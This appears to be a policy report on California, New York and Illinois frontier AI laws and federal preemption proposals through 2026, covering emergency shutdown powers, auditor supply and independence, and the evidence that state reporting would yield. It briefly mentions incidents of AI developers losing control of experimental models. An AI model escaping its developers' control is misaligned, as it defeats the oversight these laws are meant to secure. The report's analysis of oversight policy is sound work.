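This argument supports keeping the power narrow, but not going without it. Stopping an experimental model is far less disruptive than switching off a product that millions of people use, and July's incident involved experimental models. The state could act quickly against systems in testing and require stronger evidence before acting against those in public use. It could also make emergency orders expire after a day or two unless a judge extended them. Officials already order evacuations before they know whether a fire will reach a town, because waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose.

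The alternative is to leave the decision to the developer, which knows its systems best but loses money and research time by stopping. Verification organizations could help by examining the technical evidence for the state. But they would have to know the developer's systems beforehand, because an emergency would leave too little time to learn how a large lab works.

### Whether there are enough auditors

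The Business Software Alliance opposed AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked common standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. The two new laws address some of these concerns. SB 813's working groups can develop standards, and AB 1405 regulates auditors' conduct, but neither law provides training or funding for auditors.

The number of auditors needed depends heavily on what legislators require. METR's review of one subject at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. If reviewing each monthly report from five labs took as much work, the 60 reports a year would need about 30 full-time experts. Checking figures on computing power should be easier. But if the state required independent testing at 1,000 AI companies, even one such review at each would take 500 people working for a year.

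Demand for auditors is also growing outside California. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Several governments may soon rely on the same few auditing organizations.

Auditors' independence could be harder to secure than their skill. Of the people who worked on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' November study of California's frontier law, one contributor has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how easily experts move between the companies and the institutions that might oversee them. A 12-month ban on moving between an auditor and its client would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also shrink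 the supply of auditors.

Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, replied that people would move into the field once there was a market for their work. That is plausible over several years. The state could help by requiring audits of the largest developers first and adding others as the number of auditors grew. The first audits would then also cover the developers whose failures could do the most damage.

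### Who volunteers for an audit

Until a law makes audits compulsory, SB 813 may mostly attract companies that already expect to do well. Suppose four careful developers each have a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and four careless developers each have a 30% chance. If only the careful developers volunteer, auditors would report a flaw rate of about 5%, although the average across all eight is 17.5%. Legislators who took the audit results as typical would underestimate the risk by more than two-thirds.

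This can happen. Under New York City's hiring law, some employers paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

Voluntary audits still have some value because they give auditors practice and let the state test its criteria before legal duties depend on them. Business customers and insurers could also ask why a developer had refused an audit, which would put pressure on companies that the law doesn't reach. To show how strong that pressure is, the Government Operations Agency could publish how many audits companies commission and how many they abandon, but it should not treat the results as representative.

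The problem may be temporary for the largest developers, because Illinois will require them to have audits from 2028, whether or not they volunteer for them in California. If the compulsory audits reveal problems that voluntary audits missed in 2027, California will have good reason to require its own.

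## Federal preemption and what it would remove, 2025 to 2026

Congress could override most of these state laws with one paragraph of legislation, and between May 2025 and September 2026 its members made at least five proposals to override some or all of them. None had become law by early December 2026, and the three leading proposals at that point would leave stronger state laws in place. President Trump has used lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies against state AI laws, but these give him much less power over a state statute than Congress has.

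### The forms preemption can take

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. In field preemption, Congress includes no such clause but regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude states have no room to regulate it. Nuclear safety is the standard example of field preemption. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court still let California halt new nuclear plants because the state's stated reason was the economic risk of having nowhere to put the waste.

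Conflict preemption needs no clause either. A state law gives way if nobody can obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress set out to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because the suit would have obstructed federal regulators' deliberate decision to let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court applied the conflict rules even though the federal statute said that meeting its standards did not excuse a company from ordinary liability. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a state that restricted a model federal officials had approved.

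These doctrines explain how a court finds preemption, but how much a state may still add matters more to its legislature. A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states demand more, while a federal ceiling stops them from going beyond the federal rule. A moratorium bars state rules for a period, and Congress can impose one without creating any federal rule.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws on AI and automated decisions into a budget bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The institute LawAI later wrote that the ban would have replaced AI-specific state laws with "essentially nothing".

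Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, fought the ban by publishing examples of what it would cover. The committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists California's laws on training data and on marking AI content, and a New York proposal that chatbot companies give suicide hotline information when a conversation turns to self-harm. According to a longer committee list, states could not even have enforced rules on how their own agencies buy and use AI. Although an opponent compiled these examples, they fit the ban's wording, which covered almost every kind of AI law.

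Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version that would have spared some child safety laws if they did not burden AI too heavily. Cantwell was not satisfied, and Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Supporters tried again that autumn to pass a moratorium by adding it to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected, and Congress passed the bill without it.

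### Why an executive order can't do the same

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to recommend a law preempting state AI rules that conflict with the administration's policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The order also directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome.

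The request for legislation was necessary because an executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself. The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is an instruction to people who work for the president. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules, even to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

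Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation only if Congress has given them authority over the subject. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked whether state AI laws might be "effectively prohibiting" wireline telecommunications services. It cited Section 253(a) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stops states from preventing a company from offering such services. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority over information services like AI, and that its question was too vague to support a rule. Section 253(a) would be hard to apply to the frontier laws, because requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework doesn't prevent any company from offering telecommunications services.

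The order also told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband grants from states with AI laws the department judged too burdensome, and told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly, but the Supreme Court ruled in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) that Congress may not threaten a state with a loss so large that the state has no real choice. An agency has an even weaker legal case when it adds a condition to money Congress has already granted, and Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without any condition about AI. Even if a condition is valid, a state can keep its law by giving up the grant.

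Litigation has had the most visible effect. The order criticized Colorado's law on automated decisions, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged the law in court. Soon after that challenge, the state replaced it with a much weaker one. The administration got much of what it wanted without a final ruling, but Governor Polis had long wanted changes, so the federal challenge may only have hurried legislators.

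### The interstate commerce argument

The order directed the new task force to consider whether state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. A state law can be challenged on this ground even if Congress has passed no AI statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade excessively.

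The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's Proposition 12. The law bans the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in very small pens, or from their offspring. Because most of California's pork comes from other states, producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina. The Supreme Court held that a law's effects outside the state do not by themselves make it unconstitutional.

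The justices disagreed much more about the producers' other claim, that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeded the benefits to Californians. Five voted to dismiss it, some because they thought judges cannot weigh money against the humane treatment of animals, and others because they thought the producers had not alleged a large enough burden. The other four would have let the claim continue.

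SB 53 looks fairly safe under this ruling. It applies the same rules to Californian and outside developers, and four of the five companies Brookings lists as covered are based in California or have a parent company that is, so a court would struggle to see the law as protecting local business. Its burden is also mostly paperwork that the companies were largely producing already.

The computing limits that California legislators proposed in December 2026 would be easier to challenge. Proposition 12 controls sales in California, but a cap on self-improvement could apply to a training run in Texas for a model that no Californian has used, which comes closer to regulating conduct in another state. New York's law reduces this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operating in New York.

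The pork ruling limits the help companies can get from courts in challenging a state law they dislike, but Congress could still use its power over interstate commerce to replace SB 53 if it had the votes.

### From a ceiling to a floor

By 2026, the main preemption proposals came with federal rules attached. The table shows how the bargain changed.

| Proposal | Federal rule | Effect on state law | Position in early December 2026 |
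|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on enforcing AI laws | Removed by the Senate |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Transparency, audits and outside verification for frontier developers | Three-year preemption of state limits on AI development | Succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Displaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Not passed; one sponsor has revised it |
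| Senate draft, September 2026 | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, late 2026 | A Commerce Department regulator, evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive | Not passed |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first of the 2026 drafts on June 4. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it ranged well beyond frontier models, to subjects such as AI literacy and international standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from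 responding to new harms. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan.

The sponsors had a partial answer. In a Q&A about the draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called it "cooperative federalism", like the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. State attorneys general could have received the confidential reports and helped enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would not have depended on a single office. But the Clean Air Act is an awkward precedent because it generally lets states set stricter limits on factories, and California can set its own vehicle standards with federal permission. The June draft would have shared enforcement with the states but taken away their power to set stricter requirements.

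LawAI opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors reworked the draft over seven weeks and narrowed its effect on state law, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. They announced the result, the FRONTIER Act, on July 21, the same day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, including Scott Peters, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier.

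### What the July bill offered in exchange

The July bill would have displaced SB 53, but it was stronger in several ways. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers would have had to report any loss of control and any unauthorized access to model weights. The summary does not limit this requirement to incidents in which someone was hurt. By that definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, and a company would have had to report stolen weights even if the thief had not yet done any damage.

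Large developers would also have needed an annual compliance audit, which only Illinois requires. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency, audit or verification rules was $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The bill also defined large developers differently from SB 53. A company counted as large if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that had spent $3 billion on AI in that period would have been covered, although SB 53's heaviest duties would not apply to it. This partly addresses the objection that a company with little revenue can still build a dangerous model.

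Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have had to let an independent verification organization assess their safety work continuously. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then have suspended the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. The company could have demanded a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, but disobeying the order could have cost up to $10 million per violation per day. California's November report also proposed a shutdown power, but with much less detail about who would check it.

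In return, states would have lost the power to impose their own duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause would therefore probably have overridden these existing laws, although the summary describes the banned duties as "new", which could mean that existing laws would survive.

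Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. The new Commerce official would also have had 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for verifiers, so developers could have spent about six months under neither state nor federal rules, or longer if the official missed the deadline. One supporter, in comments republished by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

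### The proposals of late 2026

Senate negotiators were still considering preemption in September, with a draft bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

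Two months later, on November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff then introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three proposals preempts stronger state laws, and called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

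The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require a license before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. This power overlaps with the "speed limits" California senators proposed on December 7.

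Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed, so leaving state laws in place has a practical advantage. If Congress passed the act on July 1, 2027, these measures would begin in January 2029. State rules could cover the interval for everything except emergencies. The secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. A federal ceiling on state rules with the same delay would have suspended most frontier duties for those 18 months.

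But dropping preemption may have lost votes. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though he and Trahan are still talking, and that Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE AI Act. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump could veto what they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences among state laws. A bill that needs Republican votes may well bring preemption back.

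### The White House Accord

The administration has also pursued voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord with Trump. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

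The Accord is a voluntary agreement, not federal law, so it doesn't preempt state laws, and a company violates no statute by ignoring it. But a company that falsely claimed in public to be complying could be sued under state consumer law, which is one way the Accord and state law could support each other. The Accord omits Microsoft, which Brookings counts among the companies covered by SB 53.

It may do more than the state laws in the short run, because its auditors would arrive a year before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. That would complicate one of the better state experiments, because researchers couldn't credit Illinois with getting companies to hire auditors if they already had them. Researchers could still examine whether audits become more thorough or more public, since Illinois requires companies to publish a summary and a redacted report.

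### What each form would remove

The table applies the legal forms to the main state duties. The column on field preemption assumes that Congress took over only frontier safety. The last two columns use the July 2026 FRONTIER Act and the original 2025 moratorium as examples.

| State duty | Federal floor | Conflict preemption only | Field preemption | Ceiling (FRONTIER, July 2026) | Moratorium (2025) |
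|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | Keep | Keep, unless a company can't obey both laws | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Incident reports | Keep | Keep; an earlier state deadline is no conflict | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Whistleblower rights | Keep | Keep | Unclear | Probably keep | Remove AI-specific rights, keep general ones |
| Chatbot duties | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Remove most |
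| Deepfake rules | Keep | Keep, except where Section 230 conflicts | Keep | Keep | Remove most |
| Suits under general consumer law | Keep | Keep, unless a suit would defeat a federal decision | Mostly keep | Keep | Keep |

Most of the difference between the last two columns comes from how each proposal defined its scope. The moratorium defined it by technology, so it reached chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, which all use AI. The FRONTIER Act defined it by a type of risk. Its summary also expressly preserved laws protecting minors, rules for businesses that use AI, and each state's rules for its own purchases, so Adam's Law would have survived.

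The July bill's effect on whistleblower rights is the hardest to determine. Its list of displaced subjects doesn't mention them, so SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably have remained. The duty to follow a safety framework would have become federal, but California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report federal violations. Employees in a state with a weaker law might have had much less protection.

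General consumer law survives in every column, so Bonta could have sued OpenAI even under a moratorium. But a suit for misleading the public depends on comparing a company's statements with its conduct, and SB 53 makes companies publish specific statements. Under a moratorium with no federal rule, a cautious company could publish less, leaving prosecutors with less to compare. The ceiling would not have had this effect, because the federal law would also have required a published framework.

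### The case for one national rule

Supporters' best argument for preemption is about the laws states might pass in the future. A dozen states could each define a frontier model differently, or set different tests for the same danger. A company might even be unable to obey two states' laws at once, for instance if one required it to publish a test result that the other required it to keep secret. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

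The existing frontier laws are too similar to be much of a patchwork. As AEI notes, the California, New York and Illinois laws all build on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Where they differ, a company can usually comply with all three by following the strictest, because none forbids what another requires. SB 53 also lets a developer use an equivalent federal reporting standard, if one is created.

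Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, praised it for covering only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a sensible way to write a frontier law, but the state versions also put their heaviest duties on a handful of very large companies that can afford lawyers in three states, which weakens the case for displacing them. Estimates of what differing state laws cost small businesses mostly concern laws on privacy and automated decisions, which the July bill would not have preempted.

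The argument from expertise is stronger. Federal officials, unlike a state emergency office, can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons. This is a good reason for Congress to create federal testing. But states need no classified knowledge to require companies to publish and obey their own rules, so the argument doesn't show that states must stop doing so.

The need for secrecy strengthens the expertise argument. An incident report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, and each office that holds a copy is another target for hackers. If each office independently had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 6% with three offices (1 − 0.98³) and about 33% with 20. Congress could reduce that risk by having companies file in one secure federal system that states could access, while still letting states decide what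 companies must report.

The last argument, about democracy, is that people in Ohio can't vote for California's legislators, yet they live with California's choices if AI companies follow one set of practices nationwide. The objection is weak against SB 53, because Ohioans lose almost nothing when a company publishes a safety document. It is much stronger against a California order to shut down a model that Ohio hospitals use, or a cap that delays new models across the country. Two governments could also give contradictory orders in an emergency. Under the July bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure, but the summary doesn't extend that rule to state officials. If states adopt shutdown powers, Congress will have a much better reason to settle which government decides on shutdowns than it ever had to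 cancel disclosure rules.

### The evidence that would be lost

Preemption in 2027 would come just as the state laws began to produce information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that federal policymakers can learn from California's early choices, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Those choices have produced few results so far.

| Evidence | First due | What it could reveal |
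|---|---|---|
| Cal OES's annual summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | How many incidents qualify under SB 53's narrow definitions |
| New York's statements from large developers | 2027 | Which companies think the law covers them |
| Reports under 15-day and 72-hour deadlines | 2027 | Whether speed costs accuracy |
| New York's annual report | January 2028 | Whether a better-funded office learns more |
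| Illinois's compulsory audits | 2028 | Whether auditors find broken promises that outside readers missed |
| Illinois's annual report | By January 2029 | Whether audited companies report more incidents |

The June 2026 draft would ban state rules for three years. If the ban began in January 2027, it would cover every date in the table.

Comparing New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15-day deadline is unlikely to show which works better, because a company that must report to both states will probably send them the same report on the same day. Officials could instead compare that first report with what the company knew on day 15. If early reports were often wrong about the cause, a short notice followed by a fuller report would be better than either deadline alone. But with only a few qualifying incidents a year, this would produce only a handful of case studies.

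The first Cal OES summary could be useful even if it reported no incidents. Bonta says OpenAI acknowledged losses of control, so their absence from the summary would indicate how much SB 53's definitions miss. Congress would need to know that before copying the definitions.

The Illinois audits probably matter most. Researchers could compare each company's public account of its safety work with what its auditor found. They couldn't simply compare audited companies with unaudited ones, because California, New York and Illinois regulate nearly the same companies. If the accounts and findings regularly differed, Congress would have strong evidence that disclosure without verification isn't enough. If they matched, Congress might spare companies the expense of annual audits.

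A federal ceiling could also produce evidence, possibly more than state laws do. The July bill's wider definition of an incident would have brought losses of control into a single national record, including many that are never reported to California. A national record also avoids counting the same accident three times. But a federal ceiling can't provide a comparison with a different rule. If Congress chose the wrong reporting deadline or revenue threshold, no state could try a better one, and the mistake might last until Congress acted again.

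Congress could avoid some of this loss by delaying preemption. If state duties lapsed only after Illinois had published its first annual report, federal officials would have at least one round of results from all three states. Congress could also require state offices to hand over their confidential incident reports, since a published summary of one or two anonymous cases would be of little use to the people writing the federal rules.
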